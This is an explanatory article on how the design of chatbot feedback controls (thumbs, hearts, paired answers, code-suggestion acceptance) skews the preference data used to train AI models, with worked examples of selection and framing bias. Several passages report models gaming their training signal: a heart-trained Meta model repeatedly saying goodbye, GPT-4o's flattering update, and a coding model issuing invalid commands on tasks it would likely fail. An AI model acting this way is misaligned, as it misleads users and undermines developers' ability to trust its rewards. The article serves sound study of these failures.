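# How interface design biases the human feedback used to train AI models

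## How clicks on a chat screen become training data

Preference data are records of which AI answers people liked, disliked or chose over others. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use these records to train their language models (the programs that write the answers) and to rank models. Paid workers produce some of the records by comparing answers, following written instructions. Ordinary users produce the rest when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, pick one of two answers, ask for a new answer or accept a suggested line of code.

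The best-known way to train on such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Engineers first train a language model that can respond to a user's questions. Then they collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer. Finally, they score many of the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. For mathematics and similar tasks, developers can check answers automatically, without human feedback.

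The feedback users can give a company depends on the affordances of the screen. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for whatever an environment allows an animal to do, whether or not the animal notices it. In the 1980s, Don Norman brought the word into design and used it for the actions a user perceives as possible. Both senses are useful for feedback controls, so here an affordance means an action that a design makes possible, easy or hard for a particular user.

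### One click, from the screen to the next model

Few companies have described the whole path from click to training data, but Meta's engineers do so in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold on an answer and choose a heart. This was an affordance for every user in Gibson's sense, but only for those who knew the gesture in Norman's. About one message in a thousand got a heart.

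The team then turned the log into labels, counting an answer with a heart as 1 and an answer without one as 0. A 0 could therefore come from a user who disliked the answer or from one who loved it but had never discovered the gesture. The team assembled a million labelled examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, or 100,000. At the rate at which users normally gave hearts, that many would correspond to roughly 100 million messages.

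Han and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels. They replaced the output layer of a small version of Meta's Llama model with one that returns a single probability, then trained the model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They then trained a larger Llama model using this reward model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which they had trained on paid annotators' judgements. The larger model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training pushed it towards the best-scoring one. They ran this training three times, changing only the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3).

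The last test was live, with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one, compared with the version that had no training on hearts. With a starting rate of 0.1%, the larger gain means 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. But the higher-weight version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users tend to leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The higher-weight version sometimes wrote goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished.

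Han and colleagues still consider hearts a solid proxy for satisfaction. Among new users, a heart rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score also closely tracked the live heart rate (a correlation of 0.95). The second result is good evidence that the reward model predicts clicks but little evidence that clicks track good answers, and the goodbyes are a reason to doubt that they do.

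### How votes become scores

A heart or a thumb marks one answer. When a user chooses between two answers, engineers usually turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.8. The difference is 1.2, exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, and the predicted chance that a user prefers A is 1/1.30, or 77%. Training compares this prediction with the user's vote. If the user picked A, the penalty (minus the logarithm of the predicted chance) is about 0.3, and training barely changes the scores. If the user picked B, the penalty is about 1.5, and training pulls the two scores closer together. Scores of 12.0 and 10.8 would give the same 77%, since only the difference matters. Leaderboards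 use the same formula but score each model instead of each answer.

The formula does not account for how the screen displays the answers. If users chose A because it was on the left or finished loading first, the fit raises A's score just as it would if A were the better answer. The record also loses detail before the formula is applied. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface in which labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which side they favoured.

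Coding tools can skip the reward model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a code editor that suggests completions as the programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified example, the model's reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing nothing whenever its estimate of p is below 25%. With a more elaborate version of this reward, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

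Developers must also decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a similar system with open-source tools, describes software that logs a rejection if the user has not pressed the Tab key within ten seconds or has started editing something else. The software therefore logs a rejection even if the programmer is still reading the suggestion after ten seconds. Acceptance is also an imperfect training target, because focusing heavily on it could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions, as GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

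### Which clicks train models and which only compare them

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can provide data for both training and testing a model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company uses these signals to teach its models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also tests a candidate model on a small group of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they use the product. OpenAI had added thumbs ratings as an extra reward when training the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users.

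Other clicks are used only for comparison. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes asks users how the session is going, and Anthropic's *Data usage* rules out training on the replies. The votes described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* feed a public ranking of models from many companies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a middle course, taken in a project to improve chatbots in live use. The team trained models to predict a thumbs-up, found them too easy to exploit as a direct reward, and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

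For most products the public has only the privacy policy, which sets out what a company may do with a click and leaves open what it does:

- **ChatGPT.** A user can opt out of training. If that user then presses a thumb, the entire conversation may still go into training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.
- **Claude.** On personal plans, a thumb stores the whole conversation for up to five years and permits its use in training, as Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains. The business edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes customers' chats from training by default but makes the same exception for thumbs. Owners of a business account can switch the buttons off.
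- **GitHub Copilot.** GitHub lists suggestions that users accepted or modified, along with thumbs ratings, among the data it may collect for training. The change took effect on April 24, 2026 for individual accounts, with an opt-out, under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

When users who have opted out of training click a thumb, they also consent to having their data used for training. Users who know this and care about privacy have a reason not to rate an answer, whatever they think of it.

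Outsiders can examine a chat screen's feedback controls far more easily than they can find out how the clicks are used. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies give no figures for how many clicks reach a reward model or how much weight they get. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the "most opaque pieces of the pipeline" and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and their method of collecting it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a collaboration with eBay, describes users' feedback tools as important and understudied.

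### The controls on the screen in 2026

Some controls collect explicit feedback, which is a judgement users give when asked. Others produce implicit feedback, which analysts infer from behaviour such as asking for another answer. The table also includes answer length because it changes what users are judging, even though it isn't a way for them to give an opinion.

| Control | What the user does | Where users meet it |
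|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Marks one answer as good or bad | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Google AI Studio, GitHub Copilot |
| Rating pop-up | Rates a whole session when a question appears | Claude Code |
| Regenerate | Asks for a new answer to the same request | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Paired answers | Chooses between two answers | Google AI Studio; ChatGPT (evidence from 2025) |
| Accepting a suggestion | Presses a key to keep proposed code | GitHub Copilot, Cursor |
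| Default answer length | Reads what arrives, or changes a setting | ChatGPT, Gemini |

The details differ between products, and the differences affect the data. Gemini labels its buttons "Good response" and "Bad response" and then offers a list of optional reasons, but only to signed-in users, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Gemini users can regenerate only the latest answer in a chat and can use arrows to move between versions, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. ChatGPT users can retry any answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from mid-2026, describes a retry icon that is under the answer on the web and behind a three-dot menu on a phone. It also describes settings for how concise, warm or easy to scan the answers should be.

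Chat sites only occasionally show users paired answers to choose between. Under the policy in Google's *Feedback*, the log for Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models, includes every answer offered and the one chosen, so an analyst can see what the user turned down. In an undated forum post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one annoyed user reports deleting the chat whenever ChatGPT asks "Which response do you prefer?", so that user's preferences never reach the data.

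### Two errors in one thumbs-down

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a tax return is due. The chatbot gives the right date but surrounds it with six paragraphs of advice, and the user presses thumbs-down.

A feedback record exists only because a user clicked. Many other people may have received much the same answer, found the date they needed and closed the window without clicking. If irritated users click more often than contented ones, the answer will look worse in the log than its readers as a whole thought it was. This error is called selection bias, and it arises because the answers that get feedback differ from those that do not.

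Suppose a user presses thumbs-down because a correct answer is too long. With only two buttons, this complaint looks identical to one about a wrong date. If the screen had asked whether the answer was correct, the same person would have pressed thumbs-up. This is framing bias, an error that arises because the wording, scale or layout changes the judgement a person gives. It is separate from selection bias, which arises because only some users respond. Framing bias would remain even if every user responded, and selection bias would remain even if every recorded judgement were accurate.

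Selection bias in live products can change how a model behaves. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often leave an early clarifying question unrated and rate the concrete answer that follows, and that a model trained on those ratings came to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions. Engineers can also introduce selection bias by discarding data. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model whose training data at first left out every case in which the model had issued an invalid command. Since discarded cases carried no penalty, the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by keeping those cases and counting them as failures.

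Collecting more data of the same kind corrects neither error. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 70% of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the log holds 700 thumbs-up and 1,500 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 32% instead of the true 70%. With a hundred times as many answers, the rate is still 32%, but the margin of error shrinks from about two percentage points to about 0.2, so the analyst becomes far more confident in the wrong figure.

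Collecting more responses doesn't correct framing bias either. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied and every user responds, but the button's wording leads one in ten satisfied users to press thumbs-down over something like length. Measured approval will be about 63%, whether the company collects a thousand responses or a billion.

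## Working out which answers get rated at all

The size of the selection bias in a log depends on response propensity, the probability that a given answer receives feedback. Analysts can calculate the overall feedback rate from a log, but not the separate rates for good and bad answers, because they don't know which of the unrated answers were good. To estimate the error, they first have to consider how users come to rate an answer.

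### The stages between an answer and a label

An answer gets a label only if the screen shows a feedback control, the user notices it, thinks it worth pressing and completes the action, and the company keeps the record. An answer's chance of getting a label, called the response propensity, is the product of the chances of passing each stage, all of which designers can change.

Some answers can't be labeled because the interface has no control for labeling them. In May 2023, ChatGPT users could label a new answer as better than, worse than or the same as the old one only after pressing regenerate, so an answer they accepted at once could not get that label. They could write comments only after clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe this design in *Constraining Participation* and report a survey of people who used it.

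Users also overlook controls that are on the screen. In that survey, 78 people who had used none of ChatGPT's three feedback features explained why. Of these, 27 (34.6%) didn't know about the features and another seven weren't sure how to give feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Nikhil Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people with little experience using chatbots for complex work. Four of them hadn't known that they could give feedback. A more prominent button would probably help newcomers most, so it would change whose opinions are recorded as well as how many.

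Next, the user decides whether a click is worth the trouble, and this is where their opinion of the answer matters most directly. Among the same 78 people, 17 were satisfied and had felt no need to give feedback, while only one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would make no difference. This small sample fits the idea that satisfied users stay silent. Another 21 lacked the time or interest. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant used inside Google, attributes the rarity of ratings to programmers' reluctance to interrupt their work. A request at a natural break should therefore disrupt the user less than one in the middle of a task. Companies could also show users that someone reads their feedback. Of the 152 people in the ChatGPT survey who had written comments, 17 had heard back from OpenAI.

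Users need to form an opinion of an answer before they can rate it, and some answers are hard to judge. Several people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* admitted that they didn't check code or factual claims closely because checking took too long. Answers that are hard to check may therefore get fewer ratings, or ratings that reflect only what is easy to see, such as tone or layout.

Users who start to rate an answer may quit before finishing. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022, followed a thumbs-down with a menu of reasons (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). If a product saves a thumbs-down only once the user has picked a reason, it loses the negative ratings of everyone who gives up at the menu. Users can also leave during a slow answer, before the rating controls appear.

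Finally, some ratings are lost after users submit them. In one version of their training data, Xu and colleagues removed users whose ratings disagreed too often with the predictions of a model trained on other ratings. This is a sensible defence against people who mislabel answers for fun, but it can also remove sincere users with unusual tastes. The filtering raised the accuracy of their reward model only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Retention rules also affect which conversations are available to study. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how conversations with Claude had changed over a year. It uses conversations that users had rated, because ordinary chats aren't kept long enough.

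The table follows 10,000 answers through the stages, using invented figures. Users think 80% of the answers are good.

| Stage reached | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot writes the answer | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Screen shows the thumbs | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| User notices them | 3,200 | 800 |
| User thinks a click is worthwhile | 160 | 160 |
| User completes the click | 100 | 100 |
| Company keeps the record | 80 | 80 |

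Good and bad answers are equally likely to pass every stage except the one where a user who has noticed the thumbs decides whether a click is worthwhile. Users decide that it is for 5% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A brighter button that doubled the number of users who noticed the thumbs would double the figures in both columns from that row down, so the company would get twice as much data with the same bias.

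### How uneven click rates distort approval

In the table, 1% of good answers get a thumbs-up and 4% of bad answers get a thumbs-down. The log therefore contains 80 of each rating, and the approval rate is 50%, which is 30 points below the true share of good answers (80%).

Survey researchers have a formula for this error, which they usually credit to the Dutch statistician Jelke Bethlehem. Let y be the user's opinion of an answer (1 for good, 0 for bad) and p the answer's response propensity. An answer with twice the propensity is twice as likely to turn up in the log, so the average opinion there is roughly the mean of p × y divided by the mean of p. Subtracting the true average opinion leaves:

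bias = (covariance of p and y) / (mean of p)

The covariance is the mean of p × y minus the product of the two separate means. It is positive if good answers attract more feedback than bad ones, negative if they attract less, and zero if opinion and propensity are unrelated. For the 10,000 answers:

- The mean propensity is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.016.
- The mean of p × y is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, since bad answers contribute nothing.
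- The covariance is 0.008 − 0.016 × 0.8 = −0.0048.
- The bias is −0.0048 / 0.016 = −0.30, or 30 points too low.

A low response rate does not cause bias by itself. If users rated 0.1% of good answers and 0.1% of bad ones, the log would hold about eight thumbs-up and two thumbs-down. The covariance would be zero and the expected approval would be the correct 80%. An estimate from ten ratings would be very noisy (a standard error of about 13 points), but more data would reduce the noise. If users instead rated 10% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the log would still show 50% approval, despite the higher response rate.

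What counts is the ratio between the two click rates:

| Click rate for bad answers, compared with good ones | Approval in the log when 80% of answers are good |
|---|---|
| Half | 89% |
| The same | 80% |
| Twice | 67% |
| Four times | 50% |

A high response rate does limit how wrong the log can be. If 80% of all answers are good and 95% have ratings, the log will show between 79% and 84% good, even if the unrated answers are all good or all bad. If only 1.6% have ratings, the log could show almost any figure.

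An analyst with a guess at the ratio can estimate the true share of good answers. The true odds (good answers divided by bad) are the odds in the log multiplied by the ratio. Here the log has 80 good answers and 80 bad ones, so its odds are 1. Multiplying by four gives true odds of 4 to 1, so 80% of all answers are good.

Companies often care less about the level of approval than about whether a new model beats the old one. The bias only partly cancels out in that comparison. Suppose that, for both models, a bad answer gets on average four times as many clicks as a good one, and the new model raises the true share of good answers from 80% to 85%. Measured approval then rises from 50% to 59%. The new model rightly wins, but its lead looks nearly twice as large as it is. A change to the screen between the two measurements is a greater danger. If a redesign makes thumbs-up easier to press and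 cuts that four-to-one ratio to three-to-one, approval rises from 50% to 57% even though the answers are no better.

### When silence depends on the opinion

Differences in how often answers get rated are sometimes easy to correct. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are about code and half about cooking. Users like 60% of the code answers and 90% of the cooking answers, so true approval is 75%. If users rate 4% of code answers and 1% of cooking answers, regardless of whether they like them, approval among the rated answers is 66%. Because the analyst knows each answer's topic, they can compute approval within each topic and average the two, which gives 75% again. Inverse propensity weighting applies the same idea to many characteristics at once by weighting each rating in proportion to one over its chance of being recorded.

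That repair fails when the data are missing not at random, meaning that whether a judgement is recorded depends on the judgement itself. If users clicked four times as often on bad answers within every topic, sorting the 10,000 answers by topic would not help. The log would not reveal the problem either, because its 80 thumbs-up, 80 thumbs-down and 9,840 blanks are consistent with several possibilities. The answers could be 80% good, with users rating 1% of good answers and 4% of bad ones. They could also be 50% good, with users rating 1.6% of both kinds, or 20% good, with users rating 4% of good answers and 1% of bad ones. To choose between these possibilities, the analyst needs information from outside the log, such as the opinions of randomly chosen users.

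Marlin, Zemel and colleagues ran that kind of check on music ratings in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007). They compared two sets of ratings from listeners to Yahoo's internet radio. Listeners chose which songs to rate in one set, and the researchers picked songs at random for the other. The random songs received far more of the lowest ratings and far fewer high ones. People tend to play and rate music they expect to like, so the average of their voluntary ratings overstates how much they would enjoy a random song.

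Product reviews have a different gap. In *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009) report that products on Amazon usually have many five-star reviews, a smaller number of one-star reviews and few in between. They explain that people who buy a product already expect to like it, and that buyers with strong opinions are more likely to write a review than those who found it adequate.

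The second reason carries over to chatbots more easily than the first. Chatbot users don't pick their answers from a catalogue, and they have little reason to rate an adequate one. They do, however, choose whether to come back. Nam and colleagues scored the mood of programmers' messages over four weeks and found that programmers whose messages scored more negative were somewhat less likely to use the assistant in the next four weeks (a correlation of 0.15). The link is weak and may have other causes, but if unhappy users do leave, later ratings come increasingly from people who like the product.

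### How often users press the thumbs

Published rates are scarce, and they use different denominators:

| Product and period | How often users gave feedback | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, hearts | About 0.1% of messages | No negative option in the data |
| Google's internal coding assistant, March to May 2025 | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | Not given |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | About 4.5% of the bot's messages, 19% of conversations, 31% of users | About half |
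| Claude, October and November 2024 | Not given | 75.7%, then 73.4% |

The figures for Google's assistant come from Nam and colleagues, who sampled 372 programmers who had each made more than ten requests. Over about 36,000 turns, they pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button roughly 200 times. The Claude figures come from *Who's in Charge?* and the BlenderBot figures from Xu and colleagues.

The feedback rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per message or per user. In the BlenderBot row, the same clicks cover 4.5% of messages and come from 31% of users. A user with an independent 0.6% chance of rating each answer has about a 70% chance of rating at least one of 200 answers. A company can therefore truthfully say that most of its users give feedback even when more than 99% of its answers get none.

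BlenderBot's data also allow a rare comparison between users' thumbs and independent judgements. Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to assess a sample of its messages, with three workers assessing each message, and the majority judged 83.1% of the messages good. Users' ratings in the same period were split about evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down. This gap closely resembles the one in the invented example, but selection explains only part of it. The crowdworkers also assessed messages that users had rated, and approved of 89.7% of those that users had liked and between 38% and 71% of those that users had disliked, depending on the reason the user gave. They approved of 82.5% of the messages that users had left unrated.

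Combining those percentages with the published number of messages in each group gives a rough breakdown. Crowdworkers would have called about 82% of all the bot's messages good, but in these counts only 48% of users' thumbs were up. About 14 points of that 34-point gap come from which messages users rated. By the crowdworkers' standard, a bad message was about twice as likely as a good one to get a thumb, so only 68% of the rated messages were good. The other 20 points come from users and crowdworkers judging the same messages differently, with crowdworkers approving of nearly half the messages that users had disliked.

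That breakdown depends heavily on the crowdworkers. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that in an earlier test with a smaller version of the chatbot, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. By those figures, users were if anything slightly more generous than the crowdworkers, so selection would have to explain more of any gap.

The positive share for Claude is much higher, but the share of all Claude's answers that satisfied users could be above or below three-quarters. If users were four times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, 75% thumbs-up among rated answers would mean that about 92% of all answers were good. If they were half as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, it would mean that 60% were good.

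Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 to find those in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Their share of the rated data rose over that period. One explanation in the paper is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users send fewer complaints about them, so everything else takes up a larger share of the feedback. For example, suppose 40 of 1,000 ratings (4%) concern worrying conversations and 600 concern simple errors. If better models cut the complaints about errors to 200, the total falls to 600 ratings, and the same 40 conversations make up 6.7% of them. The paper's data aren't enough to distinguish this effect from a real increase in worrying conversations.

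### Who gives the ratings

Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey is the most complete account of people who rate chatbot answers. Of its 526 respondents, 76.0% had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 62.9% had given feedback after regenerating an answer and 29.0% had written a comment. More than half of those who had used the buttons reported doing so in about half or more of their ChatGPT sessions.

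These figures are far too high to describe ChatGPT users in general, and Cooper and Zafiroglu say their sample represents neither those users nor the ones who submit feedback. Recruitment is one reason. In a forum post, *Have you submitted feedback about ChatGPT?*, Cooper asked for people who had used ChatGPT and submitted feedback through its interface. The researchers found others through Prolific, a paid survey site, after screening them with questions about chatbot use and feedback. People who had never pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button were therefore less likely to be in the survey, which is the same selection problem the researchers set out to study.

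The sample was also young and European. More than three-quarters of respondents were under 35, 55.4% lived in Europe outside the UK, and 4.5% lived in North America. They answered in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, and reported their clicks from memory.

Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more useful. Frequent users, especially daily ones, were more likely to have used the thumbs, but the survey found no clear link between thumbs use and age, gender or region. People who had used other AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments, and commenting also varied by region. The three links it did find were modest, between 0.15 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A company that relies on written comments may therefore hear disproportionately from people who already know the technology.

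The survey also asked respondents who had written comments about their motives. Contributing to AI development came first, and raising social or ethical concerns came last among the listed options, although OpenAI had asked for reports of risks and harms when it launched ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this gap to the design of the controls. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it without a second design to compare.

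### Feedback that users type

Users who ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may still complain in their next message. Software can search chat logs for these complaints, so users don't have to notice a button to give feedback. But the people who type complaints are also a self-selected group.

Estimates of how many conversations contain typed feedback vary widely with the method. *Feedback by Design* cites a rate of 3.89% from *WildFeedback* (2024), a dataset that researchers built by detecting feedback in ChatGPT conversations. The counts it gives, 38,992 out of 1.02 million, work out to 3.8%. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used another detection method on WildChat, the collection of conversations behind WildFeedback, and found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 conversations that had more than one turn. The second figure excludes conversations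 in which the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to complain or say thanks.

Most typed feedback is negative. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of programmers' follow-up messages and found negative sentiment in about 7% of all turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Together, these rates are more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise found that in two public collections of chats, negative feedback was common in later turns and positive feedback was rare. Users have a practical reason to type complaints but not praise, since a complaint may get them a better answer. Counting typed remarks as votes would therefore make almost any chatbot look bad.

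Users don't complain about some of their worst experiences with chatbots. For *Feedback by Design*, Nikhil Sharma and colleagues interviewed five inexperienced users and 11 people who regularly used chatbots for work such as coding and research. They identified four barriers to good feedback. The first is common ground, which is missing when the chatbot loses track of the goal and the user starts a new chat or does the job alone. The second is verifiability, a problem when users can't easily check what the chatbot tells them. The third is communication, which breaks down when the user can't put the problem into words and the chatbot doesn't ask. The fourth is informativeness, which is lacking in replies such as "try again" because they omit the information the chatbot would need to improve.

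The interviews suggest that worse answers may not always attract more feedback. A user may correct a mildly bad answer but close the window on a hopeless one. If so, the propensity to give feedback rises and then falls as answers get worse, and a log can contain many complaints about small faults and few about complete failures. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but a team could look for it by comparing abandoned chats with rated ones.

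Nikhil Sharma and colleagues then built an interface to lower the barriers. FeedbackGPT looks like ChatGPT but lets users attach comments to particular passages, compare versions side by side and open a panel in which the model asks what they mean. Twenty people each did two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers then coded every message that tried to correct or steer the answer:

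| Measure of feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Says specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Is clearly worded | 78% | 85% (difference not statistically significant) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The design clearly changed what people wrote, at least among 20 volunteers from technology companies and universities. It did not make them noticeably happier with the conversation or the finished text. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The test can't show whether more people would give feedback in a live product, because all the participants had agreed to keep working with the chatbot on tasks that called for corrections. A tool that takes more effort could improve each comment but lead fewer people to leave one, and an even larger share of the logged feedback would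 then come from the most motivated users.

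## Asking users for a rating

A user who has decided to rate an answer still has to fit an opinion into the form on the screen. The form's designers choose what to ask, when to ask it, what the rating covers, and which scale, labels and follow-up questions to use. Each choice can change what the same person reports about the same answer, so the main risk is framing bias, although an awkward form also drives some people away. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and film ratings and applies to AI answers only by analogy:

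| Choice | Example | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question and scope | "Good response" or "Was this correct?" | Usability tests of AI features |
| Timing | Right after the answer or a week later | Little direct evidence |
| Scale | Thumbs or five stars | Ratings of films, videos and product reviews |
| Labels and layout | Numbers, colours, spacing | Opinion surveys |
| Ratings already on display | A predicted score beside the stars | Ratings of films and television |
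| Follow-up menu | Reasons for a thumbs-down | Opinion surveys and usability tests of AI features |

### What users think they are rating

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik and colleagues worked with eBay to study how AI products ask for feedback. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 let users give feedback. Ten of these were AI tools such as ChatGPT, and the other 22 were features inside shops, search engines and other apps. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed three of 12 products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the controls were to find. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a prototype form in one-hour video interviews. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined that something had gone wrong and showed the researchers how they would report it.

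The users disagreed about what the thumbs referred to. Even when a feature had produced a single item, some thought they were rating that item and others thought they were rating the whole feature. When an answer combined text with recommended listings, some thought they were rating only the listings and others thought they were rating the whole answer. A thumbs-down from someone who disliked only the listings would also count against the text. Chatbots have a similar problem with long conversations. For example, Meta's users left a heart on the last message because they had enjoyed the whole chat.

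Frik and colleagues recommend placing a bold label, such as "Share feedback on image", above the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to show what the user is rating. They also suggest testing separate buttons for each part of a complex answer. Separate buttons would give cleaner training data, but the eBay employees expected them to take more effort and to confuse some users.

A label can also steer users towards one standard of judgement. "Helpful" and "Not helpful" may lead people to think about usefulness and overlook bias or harm, so Frik and colleagues prefer "Give positive feedback" and "Give negative feedback". The neutral wording makes the ratings harder to interpret, because users apply their own standards and a thumbs-up can mean "correct" to one person and "friendly" to another.

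A company that wants to know whether answers are correct has to ask users about correctness, and many won't know. The eBay users, for example, doubted that they could recognise a copyright or privacy violation. An "I can't tell" option would let users avoid guessing, but people who could have worked out the answer might also choose it to save effort.

Thumbs may be the wrong control for reporting serious problems. When asked to imagine a harmful answer or a technical fault, some users initially skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it. They thought of the thumbs as a vote. A company that looks only at its thumbs data could miss some of its worst failures. Frik and colleagues advise adding a separate "Report a problem" option.

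### When to ask

A rating given straight after an answer records a first impression. The user can judge tone and layout at once but may not learn for days whether the advice worked. Suppose 100 travellers ask a chatbot about visas and 80 of them like the answer. At the border, 20 of those 80 discover it was wrong. A form shown immediately would record 80% approval, and one sent after the trip would record 60% if everyone replied.

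Asking for a rating later has its own weaknesses. Some people will have stopped using the product, others will have forgotten what the chatbot told them, and a rating of a whole session doesn't identify which answer caused the trouble. A company could keep the immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also ask a random sample of users about the outcome later. It should record the delay before each rating, since immediate and later ratings measure different things.

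OpenAI adopted this view after the GPT-4o update described below. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The statement includes no results from delayed ratings. The eBay study did not vary the timing of feedback, but its prototype let users withdraw feedback for six seconds after sending it. One user thought this would help with something sent "in the heat of the moment". Six seconds is long enough to undo an accidental click, but few people will have tested the answer by then.

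### Stars, thumbs or a single "like"

Large services have moved from stars to thumbs for different reasons. At YouTube, users rarely chose the middle of the five-star scale. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of videos had a five-star rating, and concluded that people were using the stars as a "seal of approval". Walk, who was on the product team, recalls in *Blame Me For YouTube's 'Dislike' Option* (2021) that most votes were for one star or five, which persuaded the team to switch to thumbs. Sparling and Sen's *Rating* (2011) reports that two, three and four stars together made up only 5% of YouTube's ratings, so the switch lost little information.

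Netflix's change from stars to thumbs had a larger documented effect. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that the company tested thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016 and collected 200% more ratings than with stars, or three times as many. *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings*, published by What's on Netflix, gives a lower figure, "twice as many ratings", and attributes the increase to thumbs being an easier choice, since people deciding between three, four and five stars got stuck and moved on.

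Ease was probably only part of the reason people rated more after Netflix replaced stars with thumbs, because the switch also changed what a rating meant. In Subscription Insider's *Netflix Replaces Star Ratings with Thumbs Up and Thumbs Down*, Netflix's Cameron Johnson explains that people associate stars with shopping and review sites, where a rating feeds an average for other customers to read, but understand that thumbs teach the system their own tastes. Netflix's announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, told users that a thumbs-up asked for similar suggestions and a thumbs-down stopped Netflix from suggesting the title. The published figures do not separate the effect of this new reason to rate from the effect of the easier scale.

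Sparling and Sen came closer to isolating the scale. In February 2010, 348 people completed an online survey in which they rated films and the helpfulness of product reviews, using four scales in random order:

| Scale | Share of items rated | Seconds per film | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Like" only | 39% | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| Thumbs | 74% | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| Five stars | 70% | 4.1 | 16.4 |
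| 100-point slider | 68% | 5.1 | 17.1 |

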